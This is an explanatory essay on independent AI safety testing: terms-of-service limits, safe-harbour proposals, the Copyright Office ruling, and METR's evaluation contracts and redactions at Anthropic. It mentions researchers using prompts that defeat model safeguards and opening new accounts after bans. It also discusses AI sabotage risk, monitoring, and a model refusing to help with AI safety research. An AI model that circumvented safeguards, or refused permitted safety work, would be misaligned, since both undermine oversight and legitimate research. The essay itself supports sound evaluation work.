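Outsiders cannot check the answers to a restricted test, but its owner could let a separate group of approved biologists check a random sample and publish only the error rate. If 30 percent of the answers were wrong, a sample of 100 would estimate that rate to within about nine percentage points.

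## Terms of service and independent safety testing

Researchers need no permission to use test questions they wrote themselves, but to put those questions to a leading AI model, they usually need an account with its developer, which requires accepting the developer's terms of service. The terms include a usage policy that lists prohibited uses of the model. The developer can close the account of a user who breaks the policy, or sue the user.

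AI companies ban certain uses in their terms of service to prevent misuse. But a researcher who wants to know how often a chatbot produces hate speech has to ask it for hate speech, and so breaks the same rule as someone who wants to post it. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms deter good-faith research along with abuse. (Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it misbehave.) They also noted that AI developers have more control over access than search engines do because they require accounts, while people can search without one.

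### What the terms forbid

The rule that most directly affects safety testing is the ban on bypassing safeguards. OpenAI's *Education Terms* forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and the clause makes no exception for research. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in effect since October 29, 2025, people who circumvent the company's safeguards may lose access. Users can appeal if they think OpenAI has made a mistake.

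Companies also restrict automated querying, which researchers need for large tests. OpenAI's education terms ban extracting output "automatically or programmatically". Anthropic bans access by bots or scripts unless the user has an API key or the company's explicit permission. Researchers can still automate many tests through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests straight to a model. But they cannot use an API to test safeguards that exist only in the consumer app, such as ChatGPT's alerts to parents.

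A third kind of clause stops rivals from using a company's model to build their own. OpenAI's education terms forbid using output to develop competing models, and Anthropic's *K12 Terms*, for schools, have a similar ban. A version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* exempts models that classify data, provided the customer does not distribute them. Under that exemption, a university could train a detector of harmful answers on ChatGPT's output but could not release the detector for others to check.

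Some database companies forbid their customers to publish benchmark results. None of the clauses above does this, but Anthropic bans any conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it or others to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". This could cover publishing an accurate but embarrassing test result, though enforcing the ban against a researcher would probably harm Anthropic's reputation more than the result did. Longpre and colleagues give an older example from Meta, whose Llama 2 licence ended access for anyone who used the model's output in intellectual property litigation.

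According to *OpenAI Terms of Use*, a page on the terms-tracking website ConductAtlas, OpenAI's consumer terms took effect on January 1, 2026, and their text was the same in October. Anthropic's consumer terms of October 8, 2025, generally require users to settle disputes in private arbitration, according to the same website. A researcher who successfully challenged a ban in arbitration might leave no public ruling for others to rely on.

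### From a clause to missing evidence

The clearest documented case of lost evidence involves Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu. A research team that tested the safeguards of several chatbots left Ernie out of its main experiment because Baidu had designed it for Chinese rather than English, and because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated failed attempts to get past the safeguards. The team managed only a small separate test. In its *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the U.S. Copyright Office accepts this as some evidence that account controls hurt research.

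Suspending a tester partway through testing can make the results nearly useless. If a safeguard fails in 1 of every 1,000 attempts and the company suspends the tester after 50 attempts, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent. A tester who sees none can conclude, with 95 percent confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 6 percent, which is nearly sixty times the true rate. With 3,000 attempts, the chance of seeing a failure rises to 95 percent. The company can make as many attempts as it likes on its own model, so it can learn a failure rate that the regulator and the public cannot.

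Reid Southen, an artist, investigated whether the image generator Midjourney reproduces copyrighted material. After the first results came out, Midjourney banned Southen twice and changed its terms to threaten users who try to violate intellectual property rights with "legal action or a permanent ban". Southen opened two more accounts, lost those too without a refund, and finished the project anyway. Longpre and colleagues, who include Southen, say the cost of such bans quickly reaches hundreds of dollars. The Copyright Office objected that they did not support this figure or compare it with a normal research budget.

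Longpre and colleagues also knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection during public interest research. They withheld most of the details to keep the researchers anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many suspensions there were or which studies they ended.

Legal threats are less well documented. Apart from Midjourney's new terms, the main example comes from the New York Times copyright case, in which OpenAI argued that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking. That argument could worry anyone who tests a model without permission, but the Times, which was suing OpenAI, is not a typical safety researcher.

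A university might refuse to approve a study that would break a company's terms, since its lawyers have little to gain from taking the risk. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) describes how much work it would take for universities to keep up with changing terms, but gives no example of a university turning down a study.

Self-censorship is the hardest effect to measure, because people rarely publish accounts of studies they didn't do. Longpre et al. relied on informal discussions among themselves and with colleagues. They reported that many researchers wait to see what others get away with, choose milder subjects, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. In a talk, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre added that some worry about their chances of a job at the companies. Longpre et al. acknowledge that their sample leaves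 out people who were deterred altogether, so the paper could understate the problem. They were also campaigning for a remedy, which gave them reason to notice every example.

Plenty of research goes ahead despite the terms. The Copyright Office lists published tests of the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Bard that apparently caused the researchers no trouble. Longpre and colleagues agree that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely. They found that most research was on OpenAI's models and on Meta's Llama, which researchers can download and test without an account. The terms may therefore have changed which models researchers study more than how much they study. If so, policymakers get the least independent evidence about the companies that enforce their rules most strictly.

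### The safe harbour proposal

In March 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. One was a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting flaws. It would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which deals with unauthorised access to computers, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. The company would also waive any of its terms that would prevent the research, and vouch for the researcher if someone else sued.

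Some companies already had safe harbours for conventional security research, such as work on unauthorised access to accounts. But Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith, so researchers could not know beforehand whether they would be protected. Longpre and colleagues wanted someone other than the companies to make that decision. They also pointed out that companies cannot exempt researchers from criminal law. Producing certain images is illegal in some places whatever the purpose, so researchers who test for them need protection from governments.

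The other commitment was a technical safe harbour, which would protect researchers' accounts, because a promise not to sue does little for a researcher who has been locked out. Companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith research and would restore accounts they had suspended by mistake. They would have research proposals reviewed independently and provide a transparent appeals process. They would also agree not to limit research on the grounds that it might go against their interests.

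Researchers would accept duties in return:

- test only the systems that the company has listed;
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days;
- avoid damaging systems or harming users;
- stop testing if they come across other people's data, report it at once and delete their copies.

An open letter asked companies to adopt these protections. ARVA, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, helped write the letter and says it argues that the public needs independent evaluation of influential AI systems, that company policies can discourage such evaluation, and that companies should offer basic protection and fairer access. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, June 2024) made the case to American policymakers, noting that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety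 research.

### The Copyright Office's decision

Other campaigners asked for a legal exemption from section 1201 for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI, including biased, sexually explicit and infringing output. The Librarian of Congress, who can grant such exemptions every three years on the Copyright Office's advice, refused the request in October 2024.

The Copyright Office denied the exemption because it concluded that the methods the researchers had described, including prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards and opening new accounts after a ban, probably did not violate section 1201. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the Office's general counsel, Suzy Wilson, said the harm came instead from providers' terms of service and safety guidelines. The Office also worried that an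 exemption would imply that similar research without one was illegal.

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that advises on these exemptions, disagreed. It thought one kind of prompt could fall under section 1201, and it gave weight to academics' statements that the law discouraged them. The Copyright Office considered those statements too vague. It did not require proof of a lawsuit or a threatening letter, but it wanted at least one example of a study that researchers had dropped or avoided because of section 1201, and the statements gave none.

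Its legal reasoning seems sound, since an exemption from a law that does not apply would do little for researchers. But the demand for examples is hard to meet, because a researcher who names an abandoned study admits to having planned something that a company might object to. A confidential survey could identify which studies researchers had dropped and why, including whether they feared a lawsuit or only the loss of an account.

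The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the clarification because researchers threatened with legal action under section 1201 can now cite it. But it warns that other techniques may still violate section 1201 and that researchers may be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Justice Department said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but work on bias or false information may not count as security research.

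The Librarian and the Copyright Office both suggested that the issue needed attention from Congress and other regulators (Federal Register, 2024). The next round of exemptions has begun. Supporters of new or expanded exemptions must submit their first evidence by December 7, 2026 (U.S. Copyright Office, *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). Even a successful petition would not change the companies' contracts.

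### Company promises since 2024

OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal, but Longpre and colleagues still found the scope unclear. In February 2025, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testers.

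In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard promise for companies to adopt. It covers testing for any "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is much broader than conventional security testing. A company that adopts it agrees not to sue good-faith researchers and exempts them from conflicting terms "on a limited basis". If someone else sues a researcher and the researcher asks for help, the company must also make it known that the researcher acted in good faith.

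This is close to the legal half of the 2024 proposal but leaves out most of the technical half, since it does not promise to keep accounts open, restore them or hear appeals. It protects only research that people report to the company, and only on systems the company owns or controls. Adoption is voluntary. HackerOne (2026) named Anthropic among the customers that trust its services, but did not say that Anthropic had adopted the new text.

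CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026) describes Anthropic's own disclosure policy. Researchers must not reveal a vulnerability without notice from the company, though Anthropic says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. They may do no more than is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that the vulnerability exists. That limit suits a website vulnerability, which one successful attempt can prove. A model's safeguards may fail only occasionally, and a regulator needs to know how often. If Anthropic applied the same limit to tests of its models, researchers could show that a safeguard fails but not measure how often.

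### Five companies' terms compared

Davidson and colleagues collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and sorted the clauses into 15 categories, such as weapons, child safety and misinformation. Anthropic had rules in all 15, OpenAI in 13, Google in 10, DeepSeek in 8 and xAI in 7. The categories came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, which partly explains why those two cover the most. The counts don't measure how strictly each company enforces its rules.

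The study found several rules that could affect research. OpenAI must approve national security or intelligence uses, which could rule out projects with military funding. Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting this approval. Anthropic forbids building systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek restrict passing off a chatbot as a human, which psychologists may need to do when comparing chatbots with humans. Tests that breach a model's safeguards would also break the rules, even when the aim is to find weaknesses.

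These are readings of the documents, and Davidson and colleagues say they should be checked through interviews with affected researchers. Some of the rules may be narrower than these readings suggest. Anthropic's ban on manipulative techniques, for example, concerns products and services, so it might not apply to a laboratory experiment on persuasion. But a researcher who is unsure whether a rule applies is likely to be cautious, especially if their lab's other work depends on the same account.

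Davidson and colleagues propose a standard "Research Use" addendum to the terms. It would explicitly permit genuine research, including on sensitive subjects, if the project has appropriate ethical oversight. They suggest modelling it on the licences that universities already sign for commercial software and datasets. This would give a university's lawyers something more definite to approve than a promise not to sue. The oversight requirement could exclude journalists and independent testers such as Southen, whereas the 2024 proposal would protect anyone who followed the rules.

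### Open protection or vetted access

Companies have good reason to be wary of promising researchers a general legal safe harbour. An attacker they catch could claim to be doing research, and the two may look the same from the outside. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold a method of attack or used it to hurt people would lose the protection.

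That is a good answer for lawsuits but a weaker one for account suspensions, because a company has to decide whether to suspend a suspicious account while the person is still using it. If the person is trying to get help with a weapon, a review a week later may come too late. So it is reasonable to approve testers in advance for the most dangerous subjects. The argument is much weaker for tests of bias, flattery or poor medical advice, where a few more bad answers would do little harm.

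Several companies already run access programmes for people they have approved. OpenAI selects outside testers from applicants, commissions their work and decides who does what. CyberScoop reports that some of these testers work as little as five to ten hours a year. A separate OpenAI programme accepts applications for research on safety and misuse. Some programmes give researchers free credits or deeper access than an ordinary account, which a safe harbour alone would not provide. Outside evaluators can get even deeper access under individually negotiated contracts.

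Longpre and colleagues doubt that these programmes can replace independent research. They describe a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helps applicants get in, while people without connections may never receive a reply. They attribute this partly to too few staff handling a backlog of applications, and they consider the programmes' funding inadequate. Companies may also favour researchers who share their values. This evidence is from 2024 and comes largely from their own and their colleagues' experiences, so it cannot show how common favouritism is. However, Anthropic's 2026 pilot with Claude's usage data went to three groups the company already knew. Companies could settle much of the argument by publishing how many people apply, how many they accept and why they reject the rest.

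Longpre and colleagues also suggested letting universities and non-profits approve researchers. Each organisation would have its own API keys, so a company could trace misuse to that organisation and hold it responsible. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for researchers studying Meta's social media data. The arrangement would spare companies from vetting every applicant while keeping unvetted people away from the most sensitive tests. It would fail if companies chose only a few friendly partners, so Longpre and colleagues proposed that the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, an American programme that shares computing and data with researchers, help choose the partners.

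## What outside evaluators of AI companies may publish

An outside evaluator under contract to an AI company can see things that ordinary users can't, such as unreleased models and internal documents, but the contract also governs what the evaluator may publish. METR, one of the three groups in Anthropic's pilot with Claude's usage data, has described its terms in enough detail to show how they have changed. During 2026, AI companies gave up some of their power to block METR's reports, but they could still remove facts from them. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

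METR has more financial independence than most evaluators. It relies mainly on donations and accepts no money from AI companies or from employees of the leading ones, though the companies give it a lot of free use of their models. METR's *Updates* page records about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. An AI company can't threaten METR's budget, but it can end the access METR needs to review internal evidence.

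### Reviews that needed a company's approval

Under its earlier contracts, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to the companies for review and approval. A company with the right to approve reports can block one without giving a reason, and the public may never learn that it existed. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never meant to claim that it had audited anything or held companies to account.

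Anthropic took a more open approach in 2025, when it gave METR both the full and redacted versions of a risk report it had written and asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. The report argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) found that the redactions were small and that the public version marked each one where it occurred. The redactions covered details of how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, what distinguishes one generation of models from the next, and how far its internal research had progressed.

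Only one group of redactions affected METR's assessment. These covered confidential comparisons between models, which METR used to decide whether Opus 4 was far more capable than its predecessor and whether the conclusions also held for Opus 4.1. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the comparisons for the public. The final report disclosed that METR had received an estimate of the increase in computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, but left out the estimate. METR thought this was appropriate.

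An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues with Anthropic's report, while the published version lists 9 minor and 3 significant ones. Anthropic had fixed many of the original 23 by improving its report, and some of the final 12 were new. Such improvements are a good reason for evaluators to show a company their draft, but the public sees only the problems that remain, so the company's first attempt looks better than it was.

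METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions its assessment depended on. METR published the questions but could not publish the answers.

### Four questions about five redactions

METR used the same approach in March 2026 for a risk report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* asked four questions about what Anthropic had removed from the public version:

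- **Scope:** what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** does METR agree with the reasons the company gave?
- **Balance:** do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality:** do any of the redactions bear on METR's own disagreements with the report?

Anthropic made five redactions and explained each in a footnote. It cited "intellectual property protection" for four of them. METR found that one of these four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. Anthropic cited public safety for the fifth redaction, and METR would have cited operational security as well.

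METR concluded that publishing any of the five redacted passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It thought Anthropic could have released some information from one passage with little downside. The redacted material had little influence on METR's conclusions.

These cases were easy because the evaluator did not need the secrets. The review still told readers that a label was slightly wrong and that part of a passage was harmless, which nobody outside Anthropic could otherwise have known. But METR could only recommend publication, and Anthropic decided whether to publish.

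The materiality question is also limited to whether a redaction affects something METR disputes. If the only good evidence for a claim is in a redacted passage and METR finds that evidence convincing, the redaction affects no disagreement. But a legislator who wanted to check the claim would still lack that evidence.

A larger gap is the information that never entered the risk report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions in private, and METR did not assess whether the company should have published the answers. For example, METR objected that Anthropic had not analysed why Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. Anthropic then privately explained the cause, and METR withdrew the objection. Readers can see that the explanation satisfied METR, but they don't know what it was.

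A count of redactions covers only what a company writes into its report and then removes. A company could keep the count low by leaving sensitive facts out of the draft and giving them to the evaluator separately. There is no sign that Anthropic did this on purpose, but the answers to the four questions would not show whether it had.

METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated February 11 and March 3. METR (2026) published both reviews, each with an appendix on the differences, and promised another if later changes to the public report affected its opinions. Readers can therefore see how METR's judgement changed as Anthropic revised the text.

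In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger that AI could automate AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR also published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's public text. Its need for access evidently did not stop it from publishing serious criticism.

METR's own rules limit what its staff can say between reports. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and, except in official communications, tells employees to use only public information when they comment on AI companies. Even confirming that METR lacks access to something counts as a slip, because it helps people guess what METR does have. A legislative aide who calls a METR researcher for background should therefore learn only what is already public about a company.

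### The Frontier Risk Report and the silent exit

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, assesses the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, including unreleased systems. None of the four companies had the right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on its earlier contracts.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, and confidential information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which of its confidential information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. A week before the planned publication date, METR sent the companies a draft so they would know what was coming. It made minor edits and additions in response to their comments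 but did not ask for their approval.

A company could leave the project without any announcement until it had approved the disclosure of its information. METR calls this a silent exit. A company could keep itself out of the report this way, but no single company could veto it. Readers know that four companies stayed to the end but cannot tell whether others started and left. If the companies with the worst results were most likely to leave, the published results would look too favourable, like the average in the invented example of ten assessments with three withheld.

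The option to leave also gives a company more leverage over redactions, because it could withdraw entirely if METR insisted on publishing one fact. METR could prevent companies from leaving unnoticed by naming the participants at the start. But because participation is voluntary, fewer companies might then agree to take part, and the project could end up with less evidence overall.

The companies could also redact or anonymise any confidential information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. The companies removed several interesting details that supported the report's main claims, and METR did not mark where. Readers of the March review knew that it had five redactions, but readers of the *Frontier Risk Report*, which was published under newer terms,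 don't know how many it has.

METR disclosed that wanting to stay on good terms with the companies had affected its choices. This was one reason it offered the silent exit. METR also set a fairly high bar for contesting a redaction and tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

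Leaving out claims an evaluator cannot defend is good practice. Avoiding comparisons between companies, however, is a loss for policymakers, because a regulator with a small staff would want to know which company to look at first. No contract term appears to have required METR to avoid comparisons. Better publication rights alone would therefore not have produced them, as long as METR needed the companies to take part again.

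METR stands by its conclusions and wants clearer standards for what companies disclose in future assessments. In the spring, METR probably needed the relationship more than the companies needed the evaluation, as one commenter on the summary thought, but by September the leaders of two of the companies were publicly inviting evaluators in.

### What evaluators asked for in September

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both said they would welcome embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a company with access close to an employee's. Amodei said these evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", meaning the company could not approve, change or block them. OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

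On September 18, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of organisations that assess AI, replied with an open letter. METR belongs to the coalition, as does an institute founded by Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell were among dozens of signatories. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter set these conditions:

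- the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as the company's own assessors;
- access to the board and the company's other governing bodies;
- freedom to publish the results;
- protection from retaliation;
- several evaluators at each company, with different perspectives and specialities.

If an evaluator could not publish a fact, access to the board would still let it tell people with power over the company's managers. Having several evaluators would reduce dependence on one organisation's judgement and make retaliation less effective, since a company that removed one critic would still have others. Members of the coalition could do this work themselves, so they have an interest in generous terms, but the public has much the same interest.

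### Evaluators whom the company pays

Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic would pay for the work itself and acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. There were no agreed standards for such evaluations.

If METR offends a company, it may lose access. An evaluator that the company pays may also lose income, and a consultancy may hope to sell the company other services. If companies paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators, that would remove part of this pressure. Evaluators could still lose access, as METR could now even though it takes no company money.

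### The negotiations that Reuters described

The companies offered evaluators less editorial freedom in negotiations than they promised. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources were two people familiar with the talks, who did not want to be named.

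The companies feared that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. One proposed safeguard was to have company employees watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Both are reasonable ways to protect trade secrets, but employees may speak less freely to an evaluator when a colleague is listening. The ban could also rule out a joint project such as the *Frontier Risk Report* if it applied to whole organisations. It would do much less damage if it applied only to individuals, because an organisation could send a different team to each company.

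*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) gives more of the timeline and the companies' replies. According to the two sources, both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5. By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all its work with evaluators. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, findings and publication decisions. With new firms, it kept a right to review and approve reports until the firms knew its models better. OpenAI denied wanting approval over entire reports. It said it normally removed confidential details and that evaluators could disclose any large cuts.

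These replies confirm part of the story. A right to sign off on a report is editorial control, whatever the reason for it, and Anthropic applies it to the firms least experienced in resisting a company's requests. Faculty seems to be one of these firms, although Anthropic's reply, as Stan reports it, names none. OpenAI's terms are better on this point, but they don't define a large cut, and a small cut of one sentence can still remove the most important fact in a report.

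Reuters also saw a contract stating that the AI companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. If that is accurate, some companies have accepted far more open terms than Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking in early October.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

On October 15, two days after the Reuters article, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working in its offices. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, describes their access to internal systems as employee-level. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic could not veto the conclusions they published. But it could still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes reports in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

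METR's next publication still fell under an older agreement. It was one of two METR reviews of sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed on October 20, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, that Anthropic had the right to veto the review and redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. After Anthropic's feedback, METR made small changes, mainly to wording and clarity, but did not change its conclusions.

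Anthropic had a veto over the review and, to its credit, did not use it even though the review was critical. A veto can still affect what an evaluator writes, because the evaluator knows about it while drafting, and outsiders can't measure that effect from the published text.

The review also shows that "no redactions" does not guarantee that readers see all the evidence. METR had read the internal version of the risk report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version. Readers learned that these examples gave METR a lower opinion of the company's monitoring than the public evidence did, but they could not examine the examples themselves. Anthropic did not need to redact the review to keep the examples secret, because it had already removed them from its own public report.

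On November 5, METR published a much deeper study under very different terms. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive internal data. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

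| METR publication | Could a company block it? | What could a company remove? | What did METR tell readers about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | No, but it could leave silently beforehand | Its own confidential information | Only those METR judged highly relevant |
| Review of October 20, 2026 | Yes | Any part | There were none |
| Assessment of November 5, 2026 | Anthropic had said it would not veto METR's conclusions | Any information that was not public | They included most of the best evidence, and a table describes what was important |

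METR negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used this right fully, and its assessment includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe even in the table, because a clear description would have revealed the secret.

The November terms were better than the earlier ones in nearly every formal respect, yet the public saw less of the evidence behind the main conclusion than in March. This is probably because METR had deeper access in November, when it worked with internal data that Anthropic had never meant to publish. In March it had relied mainly on a document that the company wrote with publication in mind. As access deepens, the right to redact therefore matters more, and the right to veto may matter less.

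### When the trade secret is the evidence

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. The two kinds of information were mostly separate in the March review, but they are much harder to separate when the question is how fast a company's AI is improving.

Suppose a company finds a training method that halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. The size of the gain and a hint about its source would help rivals see where to look. An evaluator needs the same facts to estimate how quickly the company's models will become more dangerous. Removing the technical details would protect some of the secret, but rivals might still infer from the size of the gain that the method is worth pursuing.

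Anthropic's reason for its November redactions is therefore plausible. It is also partly a safety argument, since anyone who worries about AI developing too quickly has grounds not to help other developers speed up. But a company could give the same reason for hiding almost any evidence of rapid progress, and rapid progress is what policymakers most need to know about.

A small omission can make a public report sound more certain than the private version. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated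 from the private version's figures that one leading indicator pointed to a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The public statement was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty. If the estimate of 1.97 had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the chance that the true factor is above two would be about 44 percent. Anthropic thought its estimate was probably too high, and lowering the centre to 1.9 to allow for that would reduce the chance to about 31 percent. A legislator who read "not yet" would be unlikely to guess that the chance might be that large.

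This omission seems to have had little to do with trade secrets, since a statement of uncertainty gives a rival little to copy. An evaluator with the private text could notice the difference and publish it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November 5, agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

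### Who should decide

Under the terms METR has described, the company decides what is confidential. It knows best what a rival could use, but it also benefits from hiding facts that might lead to regulation or frighten investors. Reuters notes that both companies may soon sell shares to the public.

Giving the evaluator the final decision would remove this conflict of interest, but METR would not suffer the harm if it misjudged what a competitor could learn from a number. A company that feared such a mistake would probably show METR less, so the full freedom to publish that the September letter demanded might in practice leave evaluators with fewer facts to publish.

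A contract between an AI company and an evaluator could appoint a neutral arbitrator with technical knowledge to read a disputed passage and rule on it within a few days. The protective order in the copyright suit over ChatGPT conversations similarly prevents either side from settling a dispute about access alone. The March review suggests that many disputes would be about labels or single sentences. The November material would be harder to rule on, because the same number may be both the secret and the evidence.

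Time limits on redactions would help in such cases. A training method that would give rivals an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, and Anthropic's stated reason for the redaction would then no longer apply. Publishing the redacted evidence after a year would be too late for most policy decisions, but it would let readers check whether METR had interpreted it well and judge how far to trust METR's next report.

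### Whether a note about missing evidence is enough

METR's note that the November assessment omitted important information was useful. Without it, readers might have assumed the published evidence was complete and found the conclusions poorly supported, or believed they had checked the whole argument when they had seen only part of it.

How well a note can replace redacted evidence depends on what was redacted. If it was a clear measurement, an honest evaluator can report what follows from it, and readers lose little except the ability to check. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. Other experts might have weighed it differently, but they can't reach their own conclusions from a note that leaves the evidence out.

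An evaluator could reduce this problem by publishing two judgements, one based only on the public evidence and one based on everything. The difference shows how much work the hidden evidence is doing. If *p* is the probability that the evaluator gives to a claim on the public evidence and *q* the probability on all the evidence, the weight of the hidden part is

[*q* / (1 − *q*)] ÷ [*p* / (1 − *p*)].

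Suppose a claim is 50 percent likely on the public evidence and 80 percent likely on the full evidence. The unpublished evidence has raised the odds from 1 to 4, a factor of four. A reader who suspects that the evaluator gave it too much weight might use a factor of two instead, which gives odds of 2, or about 67 percent. This reader still can't check the unpublished evidence, but can see how much the conclusion depends on trusting the evaluator.

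A separate team without access to the confidential material should make the judgement from public evidence, because people find it hard to ignore what they have already seen. The method also reveals whether that material raises or lowers the evaluator's opinion. METR already disclosed this in October, when it reported that the withheld examples had lowered its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

### A request from Parliament

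On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the full text of METR's November assessment and the basis for the redactions.

Anthropic refused on December 4. White (2026) wrote in the company's reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White, who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that the company continued to assess.

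In the letter, Anthropic also broadly endorsed METR's conclusions. METR had found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" seen between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's agreement makes it less likely that METR exaggerated, since the company has seen all the evidence. The agreement is weaker evidence against an error that suits both organisations. A committee that has seen neither the evidence nor the disagreements about it has to take their word.

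Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne accepted the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

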